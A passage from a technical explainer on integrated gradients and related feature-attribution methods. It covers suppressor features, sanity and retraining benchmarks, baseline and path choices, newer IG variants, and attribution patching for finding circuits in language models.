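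$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The first measurement, $x_1$, contains the target $z$ plus noise, and the second, $x_2$, contains only the same noise. Nobody could predict $z$ from $x_2$ alone, but the model $F = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly because the noise cancels.

The gradient is $(1, -1)$ for every input. Suppose $z = -1$ and $\eta = 3$, so the input is $(2, 3)$ and the output is −1. With a baseline of zero, IG gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −3. These scores describe the model correctly, since setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output from −1 to 2 and makes the model get the sign of the target wrong. The suppressor's score is larger in magnitude because it affects the output more for this input.

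The same scores would mislead someone trying to learn about the target. Suppose a skin thermometer responds to both a patient's fever and the room's temperature, and a second sensor measures only the room's temperature. A model that detects fever should subtract the second reading from the first, so the second reading gets a large score. A doctor who concluded from that score that warm rooms are a sign of illness would be wrong.

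Wilming and colleagues define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this definition, the gradient, IG, SHAP and tests that delete features are all wrong about the suppressor, $x_2$. Their formula for IG wrongly contains squared feature values, since for a linear model the score is the weight times the change in the feature. But IG still gives the suppressor a nonzero score whenever it differs from its baseline. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used statistics of the data as well as the model.

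Their definition suits a scientist who uses a model to study the world, but it is the wrong standard for causes inside the model. They write that a user who saw that $x_2$ must change to flip a prediction might "erroneously" conclude that $x_2$ influences the classifier's decision. That conclusion is correct, because changing $x_2$ changes the decision. The user would be wrong to infer that $x_2$ is associated with the target.

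The example also assumes a linear model and a suppressor with no association, which Wilming and colleagues don't expect to be typical of real data. An earlier study of simulated data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same behaviour in many methods. It described the effect in practice as hard to estimate and recommended simulations tailored to each field.

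### Randomised weights

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Researchers can test this necessary condition without knowing the network's mechanism. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

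The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Randomising the weights barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, so those maps gave little information about what the classifier had learned.

Adebayo and colleagues got different results for IG depending on how they compared the heat maps. The outline of a bird remained visible even after they randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

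IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's change from the baseline, which accounts for both results. With a black baseline, this change is the pixel's brightness, and black pixels score zero in any network. Consider an image with four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
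| IG, trained network | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | −2 |
| Average gradient, random network | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1.5 |
| IG, random network | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 1.5 |

The two networks have opposite scores for pixels 3 and 4. But a heat map of absolute values highlights the same two pixels for both, because they are the only bright ones. For a photograph of a handwritten digit against a black background, such a heat map always highlights the digit.

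The scores are correct, because a pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline hasn't changed and so can't have contributed to the change in output. But an analyst may take the bird's outline in the heat map as evidence that the network recognises birds, when the outline comes from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled the maps before comparing them, which removes the information in IG's total. Using signed scores and reporting the total would make the two networks easier to tell apart.

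*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomisation test's results depend on the images and the task. In ordinary photographs the main object usually fills much of the frame, so a map can highlight it regardless of what the network has learned. The study combined several objects in one image and trained networks to classify only one of them. In this setting guided backpropagation also passed the test. Its maps focused on the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. According to the paper, this test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

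Failing the test on a given task is good evidence that a method can't show what training added there, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can. For example, the plain gradient passed in 2018 but did no better than chance on the saturating molecular networks.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

Tests that delete the highest-scoring pixels don't require a known mechanism either, but Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a bad result may be due to the unnatural images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect. Its classifier had an accuracy of 76.68% on ordinary photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced this to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

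They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It uses the method being tested to rank the pixels of every training and test image, deletes the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method finds the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. Across three large datasets, the plain gradient, IG and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that use noisy copies of the image, one averaging the squared gradients and the other measuring the variance of the gradients, were much better.

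Later studies on small images also found that IG did poorly. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reported that IG did not highlight the important pixels well despite satisfying its axioms. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used IG to select pixels for deletion and retrained the networks, which kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

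These results are weaker evidence against IG than they seem. Hooker and colleagues approximated IG with only 25 steps. Swain and Singhi's measurements on another image classifier suggest this is too few, so the benchmark may have tested a poor approximation. A more basic objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the attribution describes the original one. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a network relies on $x_1$, but $x_2$ contains the same information. After $x_1$ is removed, a new network learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so a correct attribution to $x_1$ fails ROAR.

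The artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has a related problem. Only four of its 16 features contained information about the label. They deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the other 12. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and with retraining it held up until they began to delete the informative four. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer. But the 12 features share a source of noise with the informative four, so the original model can use them to cancel that noise, as in the suppressor example. The rapid fall probably means that it did. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, which doesn't show what the original model relied on.

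Song, Cha and Seo (2023; new version presented in 2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR also favours blurry maps. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can fill in scattered holes but not a large gap. Without using any knowledge of a classifier, the researchers deleted half the pixels in photographs of birds. A retrained network had an accuracy of 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed one random rectangle.

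They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods, including IG and the plain gradient. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81. Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better score after losing all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two independent pixels and the label equals the first one. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets the best possible score, even if the model relies on the second.

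Tests that delete pixels without retraining use the original network, but they can also mislead when features are redundant. If either of two features is enough for a positive answer, deleting just one has no effect, so it scores as useless. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared eight methods on such tests and against masks that marked the correct pixels by design. IG came first when the researchers deleted its top pixels or inserted them into an empty image, but seventh in agreement with the masks. Across the eight methods, the ranking by masks had a correlation of 0.47 with the ranking by deletion and 0.02 with the ranking by insertion. This was one artificial task, but it is a reason not to substitute deletion scores for a known answer.

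## How the baseline and the path change the answer

Some of IG's errors on the hand-built molecular networks came from the baseline and the path, both of which the user chooses.

IG scores are relative to a baseline, so they can change when the baseline does. Suppose a bank's network computes $F = 2 \times \text{income} + \text{savings}$, and an applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 1. With a baseline of zero, income scores 6 and savings 1. If the baseline is an average applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 4, income scores 0 and savings −3. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains why the applicant does better than someone with no money, and the second explains why the applicant falls 3 points below average.

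A change in scores caused by a new baseline is easy to mistake for a change in the network. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) use as the baseline the average of the protected-group members who share the person's true label. The scores indicate what distinguishes the person from a typical member of that group. They compute scores against each group's average, interpret a large difference between the scores as a sign of group-dependent reasoning, and train the network to reduce it. But the bank's formula is the same for everyone, and its scores would still differ whenever the groups' average incomes differ.

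### Features that equal their baseline

Any feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, whatever its role in the network, as the black pixels did in the tests with randomised weights. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes none of the patient's high risk to that reading.

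For example, suppose the risk is $F = \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the blood sugar reading and 1 is the lowest safe level. At the input $x = 0$, the risk is 1. The risk is also 1 at a baseline of 0, so the score is 0. With a baseline of 1, a healthy reading, the score is 1. The plain gradient at the input is −1, which correctly indicates that raising the patient's blood sugar would lower the risk.

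In a photograph of a killer whale, a black baseline gives no credit to the whale's black parts, even if the classifier relies on them. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, since a feature that counts as missing should not get credit. But black can represent missing information in one part of a photograph and part of the whale in another.

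### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions change when only the encoding of the data changes. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the first-layer biases to compensate. If a first-layer unit computes $w \cdot x + b$ and every input moves by $m$, the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$. The two networks have the same output and gradients for every digit.

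The plain gradient therefore passed the test. Gradient × input and IG with a baseline of zero both failed. IG passed when the baseline was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the inputs.

Suppose the input is a single pixel, $x$, and the first network computes $3x$ while the second computes $3(x + 1)$. A dark grey pixel has the value 0.2 in the old encoding and −0.8 in the new one, and both networks output 0.6. With a baseline of zero, IG gives 0.6 for the first network and −2.4 for the second. Zero means black in the old encoding but white in the new one, so the first score is relative to black and the second is relative to white.

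Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the inputs by a checkerboard image, and the checkerboard then appeared in the IG maps with either baseline. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Both results show the risk of choosing a baseline by rule, not a flaw in the formula, because moving the baseline by the same amount as the input leaves every IG score unchanged. In practice, the danger is software that uses an all-zero baseline by default. Many image classifiers receive photographs with an average colour subtracted, so zero means that average colour, not black.

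### Comparing baselines on photographs

Since any single colour has a blind spot, Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives on Inception V4, an image classifier:

- The *maximum-distance* baseline moves each pixel as far from its actual value as the valid range allows. No pixel equals its baseline, but the result contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it is a poor model of missing information.
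- A *blurred* copy of the photograph removes detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, so smooth areas get little credit.
- *Uniform noise* draws each pixel at random from the valid range. Some pixels land close to their actual values by chance and score near zero.
- *Gaussian noise* adds random amounts to the photograph itself.
- *Training images* serve as baselines in the last option, and the user averages the scores over many of them.

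The researchers ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs with each baseline, removed the highest-scoring ones and measured the drop in the logit. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them. This result calls for caution, because a baseline may score well by matching the way the test removes pixels. When the researchers removed a box around the centre of each map's attribution, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores.

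Later experiments have not found a baseline that is best in every case. *Guided Integrated Gradients* measured how well IG's scores separated the pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary photographs, averaging IG over two random baselines instead of using a black one raised the result from 0.655 to 0.689. On retina scans used to check for diabetic eye disease, the same change lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791.

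The best baseline can also depend on the network. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines with their own variant of IG. Switching from a black baseline to Gaussian noise reduced the overlap between the map and the object by three quarters for one classifier and hardly at all for another. Different constant colours gave similar overall results, though with each one the map can miss important pixels of that colour.

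### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, the version of IG that samples baselines and points on the line at random, replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Each feature's score is the average of its IG scores over all the baselines, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output for $D$. Suppose the blood sugar baselines are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The patient with a reading of 0 has a risk of 1, and the IG scores are 0.5, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.83, so the fatal reading gets a nonzero score.

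Even after averaging over baselines, a feature the model relies on can still score zero. In a linear model, the expected-gradients score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature at its average scores zero however large its weight. That is reasonable for explaining why this input differs from a typical one, but it can surprise a user who wants to know what the network relies on.

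Sturmfels and colleagues note that the method needs more samples than IG to get the total right. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

With expected gradients, the total of the scores still has a clear causal meaning. It is the average effect of replacing the whole input with one drawn from $D$. As with IG, one feature's score is generally not the effect of replacing that feature alone.

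### Baselines for text

For text, the usual baseline replaces every word's vector with zeros, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggested. The zero vector generally corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, whereas a black image is a possible image. Training gives the network no reason to treat zero vectors as an absence of text, so the network's output for this baseline may not be neutral. If the network gives the baseline an 80% probability of being a positive review, the scores for a real review explain how the output for that review differs from an arbitrary 80%.

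A placeholder word used as the baseline, such as the one that marks hidden words during training, at least has an embedding that the network was trained with. When Bastings and colleagues tested IG on texts with planted words, this baseline raised IG's mean precision on BERT but lowered it slightly on the LSTM.

The baseline can also be a matched sentence, which gives the scores a definite meaning but again assigns zero to any word the two sentences share. For example, the input might be "the film was not good" and the baseline "the film was not bad". Only the last word differs, so "not" scores exactly zero, although removing it would reverse the meaning. The scores explain why the network distinguishes "good" from "bad" in that sentence. A user who wants to know the effect of "not" needs a baseline that changes that word.

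### Noise along the straight line

For a fixed baseline, the path changes the attributions only if features interact, as they usually do in trained networks. The straight path from baseline to input may pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness.

For one photograph in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, the output barely changed after the image reached 30% of its full brightness, yet the gradients for individual pixels stayed large. They nearly cancelled in the total because some pixels pushed the output up while others pushed it down. Gradients at different points on the line are correlated, so a single pixel's gradients may not cancel over the whole line, and scores can build up on pixels that have little to do with the object.

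Large scores that cancel can reflect real effects. For $F = 100(x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, but the scores of 100 and −100 exactly equal the effects of ablating each input. A speckled map may therefore reflect a network that responds to scattered pixels.

### Guided IG

Guided IG tries to avoid large gradients by moving the least influential features first:

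1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that have not reached their actual values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move those features towards their actual values and leave the rest alone.
4. Add each feature's gradient times its movement to its score.
5. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every feature has arrived.

In the toy network, $F = x_1 + 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, the gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 0), so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 3 doesn't switch on the hidden unit, so $x_2$ scores 0. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 2 then raises the output by 4. Guided IG therefore gives (4, 0), where IG gave (2.8, 1.2). The ablation effects are 4 and 2, so Guided IG matches the effect of $x_1$ but gives $x_2$ a score of 0, even though removing $x_2$ would halve the output.

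These scores have a concrete causal reading because they are the effects of two interventions anyone could carry out, setting $x_2$ to 3 while $x_1$ is 0 and then setting $x_1$ to 2. But the order comes from the method, and the opposite order gives (2, 2). Moving features while their gradients are small tends to keep their scores small, which makes the map cleaner even if the removed credit was not noise.

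On ordinary photographs, Guided IG separated the marked pixels from the rest better than IG did, scoring 0.712 against 0.655 on one classifier. Even an edge detector that didn't use the network scored 0.610. On the retina scans, Guided IG scored only 0.619, compared with 0.833 for IG. Forcing Guided IG's path to return to the straight line at 20 evenly spaced points raised its score to 0.863.

Other researchers have reported conflicting results for Guided IG. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested three classifiers with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On all three, deleting the pixels Guided IG ranked highest reduced confidence more than deleting those IG ranked highest. Myana and colleagues found the reverse on all six classifiers they tested, also with ImageNet. They also found that each step of Guided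 IG took about 20 times as long as a step of IG, because each point on the path depends on the one before, so the gradients can't be computed in a batch.

### Paths through realistic images

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) tries to keep the intermediate images realistic by following the data manifold, the small, curved region of all possible pixel values that natural images occupy. It approximates this region with a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers (a latent code) into an image. The method finds codes for the baseline and the input, computes the shortest curve between them under the manifold's geometry, and turns points along the curve into images. It then adds up each pixel's gradient times its change in value between successive images. The paper reports clearer maps that are also harder to manipulate with deliberately altered inputs.

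Some evidence suggests that people prefer attributions that follow the manifold. In a user study from *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), participants judged the part of an attribution that lay along the manifold to be more structured than the rest. They didn't know the pictures were explanations, so the study measures how attributions look, not whether they describe the network correctly.

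In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the manifold path did about as well as the straight line. They used only two rounds of optimisation to find each curve, which may have been too few. The method also depends on a second model. If that model reproduces the photograph imperfectly, the scores add up to the change in output for the reproduction, unless the path is extended to the original. A black baseline is also not a realistic photograph.

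### Spectral IG

Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in May 2026, brings in the broad structure of an image before its details and needs no second model. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots \ge 0.$$

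Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. In natural images, the strong patterns tend to be large shapes and the weak ones fine texture. Pattern $i$ starts to appear at position $s_i$ on the path and is complete at $s_i + \omega$, where

$$s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

With the recommended $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern appears between 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong appears between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest appears between about 0.6 and 1. At $\omega = 1$, all the patterns grow together and the method is ordinary IG. Each pixel's score is again its gradient times its movement, summed along the path.

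Kim and colleagues' main measure, DiffID, adds pixels in order of their scores and records the network's confidence, does the same while deleting them, and subtracts the deletion result from the insertion result. Higher is better. On ImageNet, with a black baseline, they found:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
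| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG took only 16% longer than IG, but most of its lead disappears with another baseline. In a separate test on ResNet18, changing the baseline from black to a blurred copy of the photograph raised IG's score from 0.156 to 0.304 and lowered Spectral IG's from 0.345 to 0.314. A user could get nearly the same improvement by keeping IG's straight path and blurring the baseline. With text, where strong patterns in a matrix of embeddings have no obvious meaning, Spectral IG at its recommended setting did worse than IG in three of four tests.

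Kim and colleagues write that Spectral IG preserves IG's "full axiomatic guarantees", but it loses symmetry as the 2017 paper defined it. Take an image of four pixels with a black baseline:

$$x - x' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the output is the product of the two pixels in the top row. The pixels are interchangeable and have equal values, so IG gives each ½. On the spectral path, the top-left pixel rises faster and overshoots 1 before coming back, so it scores 0.28 and the top-right pixel scores 0.72. Kim and colleagues prove a different symmetry. If rotating or mirroring an image never changes the output, then rotating or mirroring the image does the same to the attribution.

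The bottom-right pixel is black in both images, but along Spectral IG's path it brightens to about 0.41 and then darkens again. Spectral IG can therefore give it a nonzero score, which IG cannot, but that score can no longer be read causally. If the output is the product of the top-left and bottom-right pixels, it is 0 for both images, and IG gives every pixel 0. Spectral IG gives the top-left pixel 0.22 and the bottom-right pixel −0.22, even though replacing the bottom-right pixel with its baseline value changes nothing, because it is already black. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their reason for choosing the path does not imply "causal or semantic faithfulness".

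### Dividing each step differently

The variant by Myana and colleagues, from November 2026, keeps the straight line and changes how the method divides each small change in output. Feature $i$ gets the share

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient at that point and $\tau$ is usually 3. The shares sum to 1, so completeness holds. But no share is ever zero. For $F = x_1$, as both features go from 0 to 1, $x_1$ scores 0.58 and the ignored feature $x_2$ scores 0.42. This gives up sensitivity (b), and with it the guarantee that a non-zero score proves the network responds to the feature.

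Myana and colleagues report that small changes to the input change their method's scores about 55 times less than the next-best method's, averaged over several measures and networks. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because scores that are nearly equal for every pixel would also be very stable. Their maps overlapped better with the objects in photographs, at 0.16 against 0.08 for IG on one classifier. On tests that use only the ranking of pixels, their method beat the strongest competitor by an average of 0.44%.

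### Which properties survive

All these variants use only the function's gradients and satisfy implementation invariance. They differ on other properties:

| Method | Completeness | Ignored feature scores zero | Linearity | Symmetry | Feature equal to its baseline scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected gradients | yes, against the average output | yes | yes | yes | no single baseline |
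| Guided IG | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Manifold IG | yes, between the ends of its path | yes | yes | not guaranteed | no |
| Spectral IG | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Myana and colleagues' variant | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Plain gradient | no | yes | yes | yes | no baseline |

The manifold and spectral paths preserve linearity because they do not depend on the classifier. Wherever completeness holds, the sum of the attributions has the same causal meaning for every path, so a cleaner map is not evidence of a stronger causal guarantee.

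### Averaging near the input

The plain gradient needs neither a baseline nor a path, but it can be noisy and it vanishes when the output saturates. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

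With enough copies, this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at $x$ is the average of $F$ over the noisy copies. It can also be read causally as the average effect, per unit of change, of changing the feature by a tiny amount in each copy. The scores don't add up to any particular change in output.

SmoothGrad requires choosing a noise level instead of a baseline. For the saturated function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves only 2.3% of the noisy copies of the input onto the sloping part, so the score is 0.023. With a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.16. More noise recovers more of the missing signal, but the score then reflects how the network behaves further from the actual input.

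SmoothGrad can average other methods in the same way. Kindermans and colleagues found that whether it passes their shift test depends on the method it averages. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad resembles expected gradients with baselines drawn from noise around the input. The main differences are that expected gradients multiplies each gradient by the noise and samples points all along the line from baseline to input.

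Tests of SmoothGrad give mixed results. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* shows examples from a pneumonia classifier in which SmoothGrad highlights the region near the lungs and the raw gradient does not. Myana and colleagues tested six classifiers and found that SmoothGrad's maps overlapped with the objects better than IG's did. But when they revealed pixels in order of score, the network's confidence rose less with SmoothGrad's ranking than with any other method's, including IG's.

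Even the plain gradient depends on the choice of units for each feature. If a bank records income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the derivative for income becomes a thousand times smaller, and income may drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom. IG scores do not change, because the feature's distance from the baseline becomes a thousand times larger, which cancels the smaller derivative. To compare features measured in different units, a user of the plain gradient has to decide how large a change in each feature to consider.

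## Tests inside language models

Inside a language model, researchers can check an attribution against the effect it is supposed to predict by using interchange interventions, which replace a component's value with its value from another prompt. The other prompt also supplies a baseline, so researchers don't have to choose one, such as a black or blurred image. In these tests, IG-based methods have often found better circuits than the plain gradient, but not because they estimate each component's effect more accurately.

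### IG for hidden units

Layer IG, described earlier, treats the values in one layer as the features. Its path is a straight line between two sets of hidden values.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed a different extension in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, published in 2018. Their measure, conductance, keeps the straight line at the input and records how much of the change in output flows through a given hidden unit. For a unit with value $y$,

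$$\text{Cond}_y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The second form follows from the chain rule. It shows that conductance is also a path attribution in the hidden layer, but along the curve its activations follow as the input moves.

Suppose a network has one input, $t$, and two hidden units, $u = t$ and $v = t^2$, and its output is $uv$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, so do both units and the output. Layer IG moves the units at the same rate and gives each ½. Conductance gives $u$ the integral of $t^2$, which is ⅓, and gives $v$ the integral of $t \cdot 2t$, which is ⅔. Both sets of scores add up to 1, but resetting either unit alone to 0 lowers the output by 1. Layer IG passes through states that no input can produce, such as $u = v = ½$. Conductance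 only uses states that an input produces, although in a language model most of those inputs are blends of word vectors that match no text.

Hidden layers also complicate the choice of baseline. Apollo Research points out that a baseline of zero in one layer may not give zero in the next, since a sigmoid turns 0 into ½. The average activation has a similar problem, because the average of a layer's outputs usually differs from its output for an average input. Scores from different inputs can also cancel when averaged, so Apollo Research uses their root mean square instead, which does not preserve completeness.

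### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues used IG to look for facts inside BERT. They gave the model prompts with a missing word, such as the capital of a country, and scored the neurons in its MLP blocks by their contribution to the probability of the correct answer. They kept neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact, which left about four per fact.

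Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect.

The drop is not very surprising, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability, and the test then removes them. In the paper's formula, each neuron moves from zero to its actual value while the others stay fixed, so by completeness its exact score equals the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. Doubling the neurons' activations is a stronger test, because it moves them outside the range over which IG averaged the gradient. But neither intervention shows that the neurons store the fact, since they could instead help retrieve it from elsewhere.

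### Attribution patching

Let $a$ be a component's value on the original prompt and $a'$ its value on another prompt. An interchange intervention, or activation patching, measures $F(a') - F(a)$ directly. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a cheap substitute, estimates it from the gradient:

$$F(a') - F(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F(a)}{\partial a}.$$

This is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every component.

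The saving is large because researchers often want to test connections as well as components. They treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's vector separately. An edge carries one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier node's output by the gradient at the later node's input.

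The estimate fails when the gradient at the original prompt is unrepresentative. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, a near-zero gradient makes the score small however much the activation matters. This is the saturation problem from earlier sections, and it can affect every edge at once. Suppose a researcher measures a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the patched model's word probabilities are from the original ones. Without a patch, the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

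Layer normalisation can cause a similar error. Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size, so lengthening a vector has almost no effect on later computation, and the gradient along the vector is close to zero. Suppose one prompt produces the vector $a$ and the other produces $-a$. The two vectors still point in opposite directions after normalisation, so an output that depends linearly on the normalised vector changes sign. But the change from $a$ to $-a$ lies along $a$, where the gradient is close to zero, so attribution patching predicts almost no effect.

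### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with IG. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the word vectors $z$ of the original prompt with the vectors $z'$ of the other prompt, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(a_u' - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial v},$$

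where $L$ is the loss and the derivative is with respect to $v$'s input. The path therefore runs through the model's inputs, and the hidden values follow from them.

This formula does not preserve completeness, because it multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change rather than multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in that step. In the example with $u = t$ and $v = t^2$, the average gradients are ⅓ and ½, and both units change by 1, so with enough steps their scores are ⅓ and ½, which add up to ⅚ instead of 1.

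Marks and colleagues developed another version for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also from 2024. They interpolate the activations themselves, one layer or sublayer at a time. This is layer IG, and it keeps completeness within each layer, but the number of passes grows with the depth of the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, call the two versions EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. For one pair of prompts and GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the approximate costs are:

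| Method | Path | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | none | 32,491, plus one to record the replacement values | 0 |
| EAP | none | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, 5 steps | input word vectors | 6 | 5 |
| EAP-IG-activations, 5 steps | activations, layer by layer | about 60 | about 60 |

The last row counts one path per layer, so treating attention and MLP blocks separately would double it.

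### Better circuits without better estimates

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and exact patching on six tasks. In one of them, indirect object identification (IOI), two people are named, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. For example, it should complete "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom threw a ball to" with "Anna". They used each method's scores to select a circuit and then replaced everything outside it with activations from the other prompt. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before, which they measured by

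$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the full model's performance on the original prompts, and $b'$ is its performance on the other prompts.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On a task that asks for the country of a given capital, the gap in faithfulness was at least 0.2 at every circuit size. The plain gradient failed most clearly on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, because the rest of the circuit was useless without the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which EAP ranked too low and EAP-IG ranked highly.

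There is mixed evidence that EAP-IG estimates patching effects more accurately than EAP, which would be a reason to expect it to work better. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with exact patching on every task, always above 0.8. But its average error was not consistently lower, and any difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Across all edges, its ranking agreed with the exact ranking less well than EAP's did, and it agreed better only on about the top 50 edges.

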